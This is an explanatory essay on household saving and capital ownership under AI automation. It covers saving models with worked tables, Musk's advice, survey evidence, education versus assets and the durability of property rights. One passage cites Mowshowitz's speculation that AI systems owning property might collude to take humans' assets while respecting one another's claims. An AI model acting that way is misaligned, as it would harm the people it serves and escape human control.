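Here c₁ is spending now, c₂ is spending later, and R is what a saved dollar grows to by then, after inflation. Impatient people have a β below 1. p is the chance that money will be useless later, and E is the average over all the other futures, each weighted by its probability. The Ramsey rule, which links growth to interest rates, follows from the same equation when it holds for a whole economy and the future is certain.

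The number γ is the same as in the Ramsey rule, and here it also measures people's aversion to risk. An extra dollar is worth five times as much to someone who spends 20 as to someone who spends 100 when γ is 1, and 125 times as much when γ is 3. Futures in which a person would be poor therefore matter far more than their probability alone would imply.

### A worked example

Suppose a person earns 100 now and lives through two equal periods of perhaps twenty years each. The person isn't impatient, and money stays useful. The table shows how much of the 100 the person saves, depending on what they expect to happen later.

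| What the person expects later | Saving, risk aversion 1 | Saving, risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay of 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Pay of 100 or 20, equally likely | 29 | 34 |
| Pay of 20, and savings triple | 47 | 28 |
| Pay of 20, and all prices fall by two thirds | 40 | 19 |
| Pay of 20, savings triple, and a transfer of 100 | 30 | 5 |
| Pay of 20, savings triple, and a transfer of 200 | 13 | −17 |
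| Pay of 20, savings triple, and an even chance of a transfer of 200 or none | 37 | 23 |

If pay stays at 100 and savings earn nothing, the person has no reason to move money from one period to the other. If pay falls to 20 in the second period, the person saves 40 and spends 60 in each period. Risk aversion makes no difference in these two rows, because equal spending is the best plan for anyone who values an extra dollar less as they get richer.

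Uncertainty is a further reason to save. If pay is equally likely to stay at 100 or fall to 20, a person with risk aversion 3 saves 34, almost as much as if the loss were certain. Someone sure of getting the average, 60, would save only 20, so the other 14 is precautionary saving. Even with a one-in-five chance of the loss, the first person saves 26. So a worker can have a strong reason to save without believing that AI will probably take their job.

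A high return makes each saved dollar buy more later, which encourages saving, but it also means the person needs to save fewer dollars to live well later. Someone who still saved 40 when savings triple would spend 60 now and 140 later. At risk aversion 1, an extra dollar of spending later is then worth 43 percent as much as one now, but each saved dollar becomes three, so saving more is worthwhile. At risk aversion 3, an extra dollar later is worth only 8 percent as much, so even three of them are worth less than one now, and the person cuts saving to 28.

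Savings triple over twenty years at a real return of only about 5.6 percent a year. If AI made them grow 200-fold instead, the person with risk aversion 3 would save less than 3 and still have more than 560 to spend later. The person with risk aversion 1 would save 50. Explosive growth can therefore be a reason to own some capital without being a reason to save a lot.

Falling prices act like a high return on savings, but they also make later pay go further. At risk aversion 1, the two effects cancel and the person still saves 40. At risk aversion 3, saving drops to 19. This assumes that everything gets cheaper, including what the person will need most. If only software and entertainment get cheaper, a person who will mostly be paying for rent and care should save nearly as much as before.

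Expected transfers reduce saving more reliably than anything else in the table. When savings triple, a transfer of 100 cuts the more cautious person's saving from 28 to about 5, and a transfer of 200 makes that person want to borrow 17. But if the transfer never came, the borrower would owe 51 and have only 20 in pay, so borrowing makes sense only for someone certain of the money. If the chance of getting it is one half, the person saves 23, not much less than with no transfer.

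A fall in pay that transfers don't make up for is therefore a reason to save more, but a high return on capital is not enough by itself. People have a better reason to save in the possibility that their wages will disappear than in the expectation that AI stocks will soar, which is the reason much popular advice gives.

### How much depends on risk aversion

The effect of a high return changes direction at a risk aversion of about 1.3. If savings triple, the person in the example saves more than 40 when their risk aversion is below that level and less than 40 when it is above. Economists don't agree on whether most people are above or below it.

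Chow and colleagues write that economists usually set the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is 1/γ in this formula, between 0.2 and 2. That puts γ between 0.5 and 5. The person whose savings triple would save 73 if γ is 0.5 and 25 if γ is 5. A 2020 study by Michael Best and colleagues used borrowers' responses to jumps in mortgage rates to estimate an elasticity of only 0.1, which would mean a γ of 10 and saving of 22.

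The formula also uses one number to represent both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to postpone spending. Some people hate gambling but would happily postpone a holiday for a good return, and others are the reverse. In models that separate the two traits, the willingness to postpone spending determines how people respond to growth. A very cautious person might then save more when returns rise, which the table's right-hand column rules out.

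The response to uncertainty is less ambiguous. In Chow and colleagues' version of the Ramsey rule, the effect of expected growth on the interest rate is proportional to γ, while the effect of uncertainty about growth is proportional to γ². So the more cautious people are, the more uncertainty matters relative to expected growth.

### Musk's advice

In January 2026, Musk told Peter Diamandis, host of the podcast *Moonshots*, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. He expected AI and robots to make more than people could want, and everyone to have what he called a universal high income. According to HousingWire, he said saving would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we said are true."

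A person's savings become irrelevant only if machines do most of the work, the things that person needs become cheap or free, the income from the machines reaches them, and all of this happens before they retire. If robots run the factories but the payments are small or go to citizens of another country, a retiree still needs savings.

In July, Musk told The Economist that money would be meaningless within ten years, but also that avoiding hardship might take large-scale redistribution, that he was willing to pay trillions in tax, and that governments should issue people checks, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Those checks would be money, which people would use to buy things that have prices. Musk is describing a very large transfer, like the one in the table, and whether it makes saving pointless depends on how sure a person can be of receiving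 it.

*Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla made a similar point in response, writing that money would be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance." Khosla expects AI to replace most jobs and has invested heavily in it, but he doubts that governments will necessarily share the proceeds.

Musk is less certain than his advice suggests. In the July interview, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he called abundance the most likely outcome but said a global thermonuclear war could prevent it. When the interviewer asked about his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that robots would wipe out humanity, he said the risk was "not zero." In the January conversation, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he predicted universal high income along with social unrest, which is one of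 the things people keep savings for.

Suppose someone thinks Musk is very probably right, and sees an 80 percent chance of a transfer of 200 and a 20 percent chance of no transfer. With savings that triple and risk aversion of 3, this person should still save 17. Doing so cuts today's spending by 17 percent and, if no transfer comes, raises later spending from 20 to about 71. Musk's forecast is therefore a reason to save less, but it would have to be almost certain to justify saving nothing.

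Saving is easier to reverse than spending, which strengthens the case for waiting to see whether the checks arrive. A person who saves for five years can still spend the money if they do, having only delayed enjoying it, but money already spent can't be recovered if they don't. The exception is spending that can't wait, such as a trip with a parent who is already old.

Many people save little for retirement, so they have little to stop. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 percent of American adults had enough saved to cover three months of expenses, down from 59 percent in 2021. Fewer than half could have covered a $2,000 expense from savings. For someone in that position, the danger is a lost paycheck or a broken car next year, and a forecast about 2036 doesn't change that.

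### Schrager's reply

Schrager (2026) replied to Musk three weeks after the podcast in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) also published. She calls herself an AI optimist and owns an index fund. She considers several possible futures and finds that people need savings in all but one.

In her first scenario, AI resembles railroads or electricity. Those inventions transformed daily life, yet American growth averaged just under 2 percent a year between 1850 and 1929. Share prices would keep rising, but not enough to make up for how little Americans save, and retirees would still have to pay people to look after them.

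In the second, AI speeds up invention. Schrager's example is a cure for cancer, which would give people more years of retirement to pay for. At a real return of 3 percent, thirty years of retirement cost about 32 percent more than twenty. She also expects old people to want human company, and thinks the wages of those who provide it will probably rise. This is Imas's argument about human services, seen from the customer's side. If he is right, a retiree's largest bill could grow along with the economy while other prices fall.

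In a third scenario, AI disappoints, the data centers don't pay off, and the stock market takes years to recover. Schrager thinks people would then obviously need savings. But this is a reason to save, not to buy AI shares, which would be among the worst things to own. Her last scenario is that AI kills everyone. Musk would then be right, but she thinks this possibility shouldn't dictate anyone's retirement strategy.

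Her best argument is that people save because they don't know which future they will get. Her weakest argument is that growing old among robots sounds grim. Many lonely people might prefer a patient robot to a nurse who has only eight minutes for them, and they would need less money. She also says little about the future Musk has in mind, in which the government pays everyone generously.

Schrager's reply defends ordinary saving for retirement, when pay stops on a fairly predictable date with or without AI. It does not show that AI is a reason to save more than people otherwise would. In her first two scenarios, most people keep their jobs and their shares do well, so a cautious person could reasonably save a little less. The case for saving more comes from a scenario she leaves out, in which the economy does well but the saver loses their job early.

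### Futures in which savings are useless

Schrager is right that the possibility of extinction should carry little weight in deciding how much to save, and the same is true of unlimited abundance. In either case, people who saved would end up no better off than people who didn't. Savings will matter only in futures where some people can pay for what they need and others can't, so the decision should be based on those.

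The chance that savings will be useless still lowers the best amount to save, because money spent today does its owner some good in every future. If that chance is one in five, it cuts the expected value of savings by a fifth, as it did for the 30-year bond, so a saved dollar must be worth 25 percent more in the other futures to make up for it.

This changes the amount surprisingly little for someone whose pay will fall. One example is a person whose pay drops to 20 and whose savings earn nothing.

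| Chance that savings are useless | Saving, risk aversion 1 | Saving, risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| 20% | 33 | 38 |
| 50% | 20 | 33 |
| 90% | 0 | 18 |

As the person saves less, the remaining futures become poorer, and each dollar that would have reached them becomes more valuable. At risk aversion 3, the person stops saving only when the chance of uselessness passes 99 percent. At risk aversion 1, this happens at 80 percent. (The zero in the last row is for someone who can't borrow.)

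The table suggests that at risk aversion 1, saving should fall roughly in proportion to the chance of extinction or abundance before retirement, so someone who puts that chance at 50 percent would save about half as much as usual. At risk aversion 3, saving should fall by much less.

Adjusting for the chance that money will be useless matters more for people who are already comfortable. If the person's later income would be 100 anyway, a 50 percent chance makes it sensible to spend between 11 and 33 more than they earn now. A 60-year-old with a good pension who takes Musk or the risk of extinction seriously has a reasonable case for spending some savings sooner, but a 25-year-old office worker with the same beliefs and no savings does not.

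People do seem to save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues review several studies of this. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that let people expect longer lives led them to save more and spend more on schooling. In an experiment there, researchers told people who were too pessimistic about their survival what their chances really were, and these people invested more in crops and livestock. A survey in the United States found that people who expect to die sooner save less, even after accounting for income and attitudes to risk. These studies suggest that a risk of extinction from AI would also lower saving, but they don't show by how much. The effect should be larger than for the same probability of an early death, because someone who dies young can leave savings to their children, while human extinction would leave nobody to use them.

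A future in which a person loses their savings, through a crash or a change in the law, counts the same way in the rule, because a saved dollar again does them no good. But they would badly need the money in that future, which is more a reason to spread savings over assets that would not all fail together than a reason to save less.

### Saving to keep one's place

So far, the person in the example has cared only about what they can buy. The rule leads to a different answer for the readers Trammell and Patel have in mind, who care about their rank.

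Someone who values only what they can spend beyond what everyone gets would gain no satisfaction from a later transfer of 200 to everyone. In the table, a guaranteed transfer of 200 led the more cautious person to borrow 17 instead of saving 28. If they compared themselves with others in this way, they would go back to saving 28. Chow and colleagues describe an extreme case in which growth that lifts everyone equally gives people no reason to save less.

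Some people would have practical reasons to care how their wealth compares with other people's. Robots cannot make more beachfront or more seats in a legislature, so people who want these will have to outbid others, however rich the world becomes. People who want money to influence society or to give away may also find that an extra dollar keeps most of its value to them long after their private wants are satisfied.

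Trammell and Patel add that automation would make a family's losses permanent. A family that wastes its fortune today can rebuild it by working, and its children can earn good wages. If nobody earns much from work, a family that spends its capital can't rebuild it. Small differences in spending would also add up. If two families earn the same return on equal fortunes, and one spends an additional 1 percent of its wealth each year, it will have half as much as the other after about 70 years.

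Trammell and Patel's prediction about who would end up with most of the wealth relies on the Kelly rule, which sets the share of one's wealth to put at risk so as to maximize the average logarithm of wealth. Suppose a bet has a 60 percent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it. Betting everything every time gives the highest average payoff but almost surely ends in ruin. The Kelly bet is 20 percent of one's wealth each time. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same assets, people who invest roughly this way will eventually own nearly everything.

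But "eventually" can be a very long time, and people with little wealth start far behind. Trammell and Patel advise them to invest in private AI companies if they can and to take unusually large risks, though they admit that such a person "will probably go bust." Simple arithmetic supports their warning. If every available investment is a fair gamble compared with the market as a whole, nobody has more than a 1 percent chance of increasing their share of the world's wealth a hundredfold. Saving more would help a little, but putting $5,000 a year into a broad fund will not make someone as rich as a founder of Anthropic.

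A person who fears poverty should therefore save and avoid large gambles, because they would need the money most in the futures where the gambles fail. A person who wants to rise in the ranking should save and gamble. Someone who fears poverty but follows the second strategy could end up poorer than if they had neither saved nor gambled. If everyone saves more to rise in the ranking, nobody moves up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this outcome for households.

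### Education or assets

People can give up spending now for income later by saving money or by paying for education. AI makes the choice between them harder, because education adds to a person's earning power from work, which automation threatens.

Suppose a course costs $40,000, including lost wages, and raises pay by $5,000 a year. If the higher pay lasts thirty years, it is worth about $77,000 today at a 5 percent return, so the course is a much better investment than a fund earning 5 percent. If machines learn the skill after ten years, the higher pay is worth about $38,600 and the fund is slightly better. The two break even if the skill keeps its value for about ten and a half years, or if automation has about a 6 percent chance each year of wiping out the gain.

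This comparison ignores whether each investment pays if the job disappears. The person in the earlier example, whose pay is equally likely to stay at 100 or fall to 20, has already saved the best amount. With risk aversion of 3, an extra dollar is worth about 15 times as much to that person if the job disappears as if it survives. An asset that keeps its value pays in both cases. Training that makes the person better at the present job pays only if the job survives, so it would have to pay about 16 times as much as the asset in that case to be as attractive. With risk aversion of 1, it would have to pay about 3.6 times as much.

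Training for different work can have the opposite pattern. If an accountant learns to install heat pumps, the skill is most useful if accounting jobs disappear. Training that pays only in that case has to pay just 6 percent more than the asset does for someone with risk aversion of 3, and 38 percent more for someone with risk aversion of 1. So some education insures against displacement, but a master's degree in one's present occupation is usually a further bet that displacement won't happen.

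*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI makes investment in people more important, and recommends that schools emphasize analytical reasoning, creativity, adaptability and lifelong learning. Adaptability fits the calculation well, since it is useful when the old job goes. The case for analytical reasoning is weaker, because AI has improved especially fast at it. This kind of advice also depends on there being enough work for people to adapt to, and if machines can eventually do every task, adaptability only postpones the loss of work.

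Schools may make the problem worse. *Training for Obsolescence* (2025) models a planner who divides teaching time between two skills. AI increasingly performs one of them at work and also makes it easier to teach. A planner who considers future wages moves teaching time away from that skill, but a naive planner does not, and the mismatch between what students learn and what employers pay for grows as AI capital accumulates. The model assumes that the fall in wages outweighs the benefit of easier teaching, so it explains how schools could make this mistake but is not evidence that they have. Still, a student who follows the standard curriculum may be relying on a planner who hasn't considered future wages.

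Assets have practical advantages over skills. People can sell shares, spread their money over thousands of companies, and leave what remains to their children. Lawyers can't sell part of their law degree when the outlook for their profession worsens. Trammell and Patel note that most rich countries also generally tax dividends and capital gains at lower effective rates than wages. They add that taxing capital more heavily than labor today would push people toward too much education.

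Education still has a large advantage for many young people, because even a modest skill can earn more than any sum they could realistically invest. A $10,000 course that raised the baker's pay by 5 percent would bring in $2,000 a year, compared with $1,000 from the baker's current shares and $500 from investing the cost of the course at 5 percent. Even counting that lost return, the course would pay for itself within six years, so shares would be the better purchase only if the baker expected displacement very soon. Education's advantage shrinks as courses become longer and more expensive, and as the skills they teach become easier for machines to learn.

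Parents face the same choice for their children. Today, education is one of the main ways they pass on advantages, and having more children usually means spending less on each one's schooling. Trammell and Patel expect schooling to matter less as automation advances, until children's wealth depends on how much their parents own, how many children share it, and how much the parents give away. A parent who expects full automation by the 2040s could reasonably put part of a college fund into shares for the child to keep. If automation takes until the 2080s, the same child would have a whole career to use a degree.

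## Who saves more, and what follows for the whole economy

If people follow the usual rule for saving, those who fear losing their pay should save more while they still have it. Most American workers who worry about AI don't seem to plan to do so.

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked a national internet panel of about 1,300 household heads about AI in December 2024 and again in December 2025. The share of workers who feared losing their own job to AI rose from 5 percent to just over 10 percent (*Worker survey*, 2026). It rose from zero to 14 percent among those with doctorates and from zero to 11 percent among those with professional degrees. A much larger share, 60 percent, expected layoffs or shrinking employment in their industry.

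The share of workers in the panel who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 21 percent in 2025, according to *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations about Saving* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026). Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than otherwise similar workers.

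Fear of AI explains very little of the overall rise. The share of workers who feared AI rose by about 5 points, so an 8-point effect would account for only 0.4 points of a 10-point increase. High prices probably mattered much more. In 2025, 41 percent of workers said they could no longer afford what they had bought the year before. Of these, 35 percent expected to save less, compared with 11 percent of other workers.

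Chapleau and colleagues think that many workers who feared AI were already short of money or expected to be soon. Saving for a bad year takes spare income and some warning. Workers who couldn't afford what they used to buy, but didn't fear AI, were 13 percentage points more likely to expect to save less than workers with neither problem. For workers with both problems, the gap was nearly twice as large.

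The question may miss some precautionary saving. It compares next year with this year, so a worker who has already cut back hard, or who expects to be living on savings by next summer, would truthfully answer "less." The researchers also describe saving as income that people neither spend nor invest. A worker who stopped adding to a bank account and bought shares instead might have reported saving less, even though buying shares is the response that matters for owning capital.

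These figures also come from people's savings plans, not their bank records. Across both years, only 116 of the 1,356 workers surveyed feared losing their job to AI, so the results for particular groups are shaky. For example, workers over 45 who had this fear were 21 percentage points more likely than younger workers without it to expect to save less. That would be alarming if it held up, since older workers have the least time to recover, but it rests on a few dozen people. The link between fearing job loss and expecting to save less also looks weaker in 2025 than in 2024, because by 2025 many workers without the fear expected to save less too.

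In *Threats of AI*, Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi found the opposite in Luxembourg, where workers who saw more risk from AI and other new technology paid more into voluntary pension plans. The effect came mainly from people in less stable kinds of jobs. To test whether fear caused the saving, the paper used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences in fear that come from something unrelated to how much people like to save. Such a source is hard to find, since most things that make workers fear machines, such as their occupation, also affect their pay.

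Both results could be right. Luxembourg is a rich country, and anyone who pays into a voluntary pension can already cover this month's bills. The Luxembourg study also measured what people had contributed, rather than their plans to save. But pensions usually lock money away until retirement, so they don't help a 40-year-old who loses a job much.

Two studies of ordinary unemployment also point in different directions. In Denmark, people who think they are likely to lose their job are more likely to hold savings they can use quickly and to join an unemployment insurance fund, according to the University of Copenhagen (2025). In the United States, *Impact of Occupational Unemployment Risk on Household Spending* compared household spending with the unemployment risk in workers' occupations and found no large effect. The results may differ because the Danish study used people's own estimates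 of their risk, while workers in the US study may not have known the risk in their occupation.

The most likely explanation for the mixed evidence is that fear leads people to save if they have money to spare. In the Boston data, people with higher incomes were less likely to expect to cut their saving. Worry about AI could therefore widen the gap in capital ownership before AI displaces many people.

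### When young people have less to save

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models what could happen to an economy if displaced workers save less. Everyone in the model lives for two periods. Young people do unskilled work, spend half of their wage, and invest the other half in machines and their own skills. When they are old, they live on the income from both and leave nothing to their children. Machines can replace unskilled workers completely, but they make skilled workers more valuable.

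Machines then unexpectedly become ten times as productive. The table shows how each generation fares in the example. The last column gives the steady level of spending that would be just as good for a person as their actual life.

| Generation | Wage when young | Spending when young | Spending when old | Equivalent steady spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lived before the change | 5.1 | 2.6 | 13.0 | 5.8 |
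| Old when it happens | 5.1 | 2.6 | 49.3 | 11.2 |
| Young when it happens | 2.5 | 1.3 | 25.7 | 5.7 |
| Everyone later | 2.0 | 1.0 | 20.6 | 4.6 |

People who are old when the machines improve own all the machines and skills, so they can spend almost four times as much as they expected. Everyone born later earns 60 percent less when young and therefore saves 60 percent less. Each unit they save earns four times as much as before, but they are still about a fifth worse off, even though the economy produces 25 percent more than it did originally.

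"Misery" is a strong word for this. People in the later generations spend more over their lives than people did before the change, but they do nearly all of that spending in old age. They suffer because they are very poor when young and cannot borrow against their later wealth.

Sachs and Kotlikoff also describe a spiral in which each generation's lower saving pushes the next generation's wages down further. Their numerical example doesn't contain one. Wages fall a second time, from 2.5 to 2.0, because savers move money from skills to machines, and they would fall just as far if young people saved more. (The paper also gives the wrong value for one parameter. The numbers in its table correspond to a weight of 0.6 on unskilled work and machines, not the stated 0.5, which would make the later losses larger.)

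The predicted drop in total saving depends on the assumption that old people spend everything. If the lucky generation had saved just 3 percent of its income, that would have more than made up for the fall in young people's saving. Rich old people do save a good deal, and they leave much of it to their families. The economy would then keep its machines, but the children of people who owned none would still start with lower wages and less to invest. The argument that these children would be worse off is much more robust than the prediction that there will be too little capital.

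Later work suggests that the size of the improvement also matters. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, found that more productive robots are more likely to hurt young workers and later generations when people save little. In some versions of their model, small improvements leave people worse off while large ones help them in the long run. Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument about so-so technologies is similar, but it is about wages today.

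Sachs and Kotlikoff show that a government could make everyone gain from the change. In their example, the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old without warning, keeps them, and pays most of the income from them to each new generation while it is young. Even the old people who lose machines end up much better off than they would have been without the invention. Their children can save and spend more, so the number of machines rises instead of falling.

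### When owners no longer need workers' savings

Automation will not undermine its own funding if owners save a lot. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) assumes that owners and workers each save a fixed share of their income. It defines "breakaway" as the point at which owners save enough to replace worn-out machines and pay for further automation without any money from workers.

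Suppose an economy produces 100, and workers receive 60 and owners 40. Workers save 10 percent of their income, or 6, and owners save half of theirs, or 20. Maintaining automation costs 25, so owners need 5 of the workers' savings. If automation then moves 10 of income from workers to owners, owners save 25 and can cover the full cost themselves, even though workers still receive half of all income. Edhan and Hellman show that owners can reach this point even if automation makes the economy less productive. If output fell to 98 but owners' income rose to 52, owners would save 26, which is still enough.

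Breakaway lasts only if each further step of automation raises owners' saving by at least as much as it raises the cost of continuing. If owners spent all their income, as old people do in Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, breakaway would never come. If they saved a larger share as they got richer, as Caballero assumes, it would probably come sooner.

Workers don't necessarily become poorer at that point. In Edhan and Hellman's model, building more AI workers can raise or lower the total pay of human workers, depending on how easily one can replace the other. If a third of all income goes to ordinary capital such as buildings, human workers' total pay rises when the elasticity of substitution between human and AI workers is below 3 and falls when it is above 3.

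A fall in total pay also doesn't mean that everyone with a job earns less. Edhan and Hellman treat a job as a bundle of core tasks that needs a person until machines can do all of them. If each job has five core tasks and machines can do a random 90 percent of all tasks, about 41 percent of jobs still need a person. At 99 percent, only about 5 percent do. Near full automation, total pay and the number of jobs shrink at the same rate, so average pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise. By then, the workers who can still afford to save might mostly be a small, well-paid group.

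Edhan and Hellman also find that investors might start relying less on workers' money while it is still useful. They assume that raising money from outsiders adds costs, such as fees and contracts, and that changing how a project is financed takes time and money. An investor who expects wages to shrink therefore has a reason to start changing early. Workers could still buy existing shares from other owners, but investors would have less reason to offer the public shares in new projects.

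Edhan and Hellman don't estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway, so it is hard to say. The share sales by SpaceX and Anthropic show that AI developers still need outside money, but that money doesn't have to come from wages. The richest tenth of American households own most of the stock held by households, so many of the buyers were probably already living partly on income from capital.

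Even if workers and owners saved at the same rate, the wealth gap between them could still grow because some people earn higher returns. Philip Bond and Lukas Kremens studied this problem in 2023, using a model that sorts people into owners and workers in an economy approaching full automation, where access to finance is unequal.

Suppose two people each have $20,000 and spend 4 percent of their wealth every year. One can invest in private companies and earns 6 percent, while the other keeps the money in a savings account that pays 2 percent. After 40 years, the first has about $44,000 and the second about $8,900. If wages are high, the second person can make up the difference by saving more of their pay. As automation removes wages, that becomes harder. This result depends on the gap in returns lasting, and a low-fee index fund open to everyone would close much of it.

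### When everyone saves at once

In the opposite situation, everybody takes the advice to save. Maresca assumes that AI will one day take over all human work, and that households will receive AI workers in proportion to their wealth on that day. A household 10 percent richer than average gets 10 percent more AI workers than average. The total number of AI workers is fixed, so one household can get more only if others get less.

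This gives people a strong reason to save. Suppose the average household has $400,000 and its AI workers would earn it $64,000 a year. If one household saves another $4,000, its wealth rises by 1 percent and it gets another $640 a year for as long as AI workers earn money. If that extra income is worth $12,800 on the day AI arrives, and there is a 5 percent chance that AI arrives next year, the expected bonus within a year is $640, or 16 percent of the $4,000 saved. But if every household saves another $4,000, none of them gets more AI workers, and each has given up $4,000 of spending.

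Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. In his model, households at first save about 80 percent of what the economy produces. Without the race, they would spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later.

More saving usually lowers interest rates, and the extra machines earn less in his model. But people who lend their money give up the capital that would entitle them to AI workers, so they demand a much higher interest rate. The one-year rate is 9.9 percent using the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of AI's arrival and 16.3 percent using forecasts from Metaculus, compared with about 3 percent in both cases without the race. The 30-year rate rises from between 5.7 and 7.2 percent to a little over 12 percent.

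Maresca admits that the saving rates are extreme. The race depends on two assumptions, that nobody can build more AI workers and that wealth on a single day decides who gets them. If people can keep building data centers after AI arrives, latecomers can still buy in. Maresca calls letting people accumulate AI workers over time a promising extension, but he leaves it out of the paper. The assumption of a fixed supply fits a founder's stake in an AI company better, because nobody can produce more of that stake, although owners can sell it.

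Households in the model also start with the same wealth and make the same choices, so nobody gets ahead. If the Boston survey is a good guide, many of the workers with the most to lose would drop out of the race to save, and people who could afford to save would end up with more of the AI workers. The 30-year real interest rate is far below 12 percent, so markets don't show such a race yet.

Households can all benefit from saving more at the same time. In the meal economy, each extra unit of compute always makes another quarter of a meal, so if every household saved enough to build one more unit, every household would eat better. Before full automation, everyone's extra saving would lower the return on capital but tend to raise wages. Someone who saved out of fear of low pay would then get a lower return but better pay than they expected.

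Buying existing shares doesn't necessarily add any machines. If worried workers all buy the same shares and the price doubles, they need twice as much money to replace the same wages. The companies produce no more than before, and the people who sold gain the most. The higher price helps the economy only if it encourages companies to issue new shares and build something with the money. Young workers lose the most because they have to buy at the higher price, while older owners already have the shares.

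People might also cut spending faster than companies could use the savings. Workers' pay is about half of US national income, so if all workers suddenly saved another 10 percent of their pay, spending would fall by about 5 percent of the economy, more than output fell in the recession of 2008 and 2009. Shops and restaurants would lay people off, and some people who saved because they feared losing their jobs to AI would lose them because of the drop in spending. John Maynard Keynes made this problem famous as the paradox of thrift. If only the tenth of workers who fear AI saved that much, spending would fall by about half a percent of the economy, which a central bank could probably offset with lower interest rates. With AI companies borrowing as heavily as they did in 2026, much of the extra saving would probably pay for data centers.

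## Whether owners keep their claims, and how ownership could be spread

Someone saving now to live without wages later needs a claim that lasts for decades. If owners had a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything, about a third of them would lose it within forty years. The average loss would be about the same as from a return one percentage point lower, but that third would have no capital and perhaps no job either.

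### How owners lose their claims

Before the First World War, French savers considered Russian bonds safe. By 1914 Russian assets made up about a quarter of what French investors held abroad. In 1918 the Soviet government refused to repay the debt. Russia paid $400 million in the late 1990s, roughly 1 percent of the bonds' original value in gold. A French family with other investments lost part of its savings, while landowners and factory owners inside Russia lost nearly everything.

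AI may change who could carry out such a seizure. Trammell and Patel write that a ruling group with a robot army could put down a revolution much more easily than past rulers could. But a group that doesn't need public support also has little reason to respect small shareholders' property. Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people will keep some leverage, because power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as to produce them. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. One reader replied that states would treat such people as a danger to get rid of, and that viruses do little harm to a state that runs on machines. The reader has the better argument, since a government that fears its citizens is more likely to disarm them than to protect their shares.

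Mowshowitz doubts that human property rights would survive. If the law lets AI systems own property, he expects them to be the best investors and to end up with nearly all the capital. They might also agree to take what people own while respecting one another's claims, and no choice of investments would protect a saver against that.

Governments can also take wealth openly and slowly. In 1952 West Germany imposed a levy equal to half of people's wealth, as valued in 1948, to help families who had lost their homes in the war or fled from the east. Owners could pay over thirty years, or about 1.7 percent of their 1948 wealth a year before interest. The economy grew so quickly that many paid out of income and kept their property.

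Owners can keep all their property and still end up with a tiny share of the economy. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on LessWrong, compares today's capital owners with Europe's landed aristocrats at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital, and the new factories and railways needed a lot of it, but industrialists still overtook them within a century or two. According to Piketty's figures, farmland made up nearly two thirds of national wealth in Britain and France in the early eighteenth century and makes up less than 2 percent now. A family that kept the same fields over that time would have lost about 97 percent of its share of national wealth.

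The essay argues that even small losses of ownership share to newcomers add up, because each generation of new owners captures part of the next round of growth. Suppose the economy doubles in each round and today's owners keep only 80 percent of their previous share. After ten rounds their share is 11 percent of its original size, but they are about 110 times as rich. Dilution therefore matters a great deal to someone who wants influence, but much less to someone who wants to pay for food and care, unless the newcomers bid up the price of something that person needs, such as land. The essay says that descendants of aristocrats probably live better than their ancestors did, and several readers objected that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich.

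Fraud is a smaller danger as long as courts and records work. When Bernard Madoff's investment business collapsed in December 2008, his customers learned that their account statements were fake. A fund run by the US Department of Justice repaid about 94 percent of the losses that some 41,000 victims could prove, though the last payments came sixteen years after the collapse. The fund could repay them because investigators could trace the money and establish who had owned what. AI makes it easy to fake voices, documents and whole websites, which could make theft a bigger problem and ownership harder to prove.

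Small shareholders can also lose out even if they keep all their shares. Insiders can sell a company's best assets cheaply to another firm they own, or pay themselves large salaries instead of paying dividends to all shareholders. If this lowers small shareholders' annual return from 5 to 3 percent, their savings after forty years are less than half as large as they would have been.

The law limits such behavior, but some of the limits are weakening. *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism* (Behar, 2026) argues that the US government is eroding shareholders' rights, such as voting for directors and getting information from the company. Behar has a stake in the dispute because he runs As You Sow, a group that campaigns through shareholder votes, but there is other evidence for the trend. In March 2025 Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, made it easier for controlling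 shareholders to defend deals with their own companies and narrowed the records that investors can demand. One controlling shareholder, Mark Zuckerberg, has about 60 percent of the votes at Meta with about an eighth of its shares. Of these threats, this slow loss of rights is probably the most likely for ordinary savers, because nobody has to break the law and people who own a broad fund have too little at stake in any one company to fight it.

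### Taxing capital before and after full automation

Trammell and Patel expect Piketty's prediction to come true after full automation, and they think a steeply progressive tax on capital will then be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. A tax on land and minerals would not be enough, because it cannot raise more than the roughly 5 percent of income that natural resources earn.

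A capital tax can slow growth. Suppose machines earn 20 percent a year after wear and tear, no matter how many there are, and owners spend 4 percent of their wealth each year. Without a tax, the capital stock grows 16 percent a year. If the government takes half of the income from capital, it can hand out 10 percent of the stock's value each year, but the stock grows only 6 percent. If it takes a tenth, it can hand out 2 percent, but the stock grows 14 percent. After about 22 years, the lower tax funds larger annual payments than the higher one.

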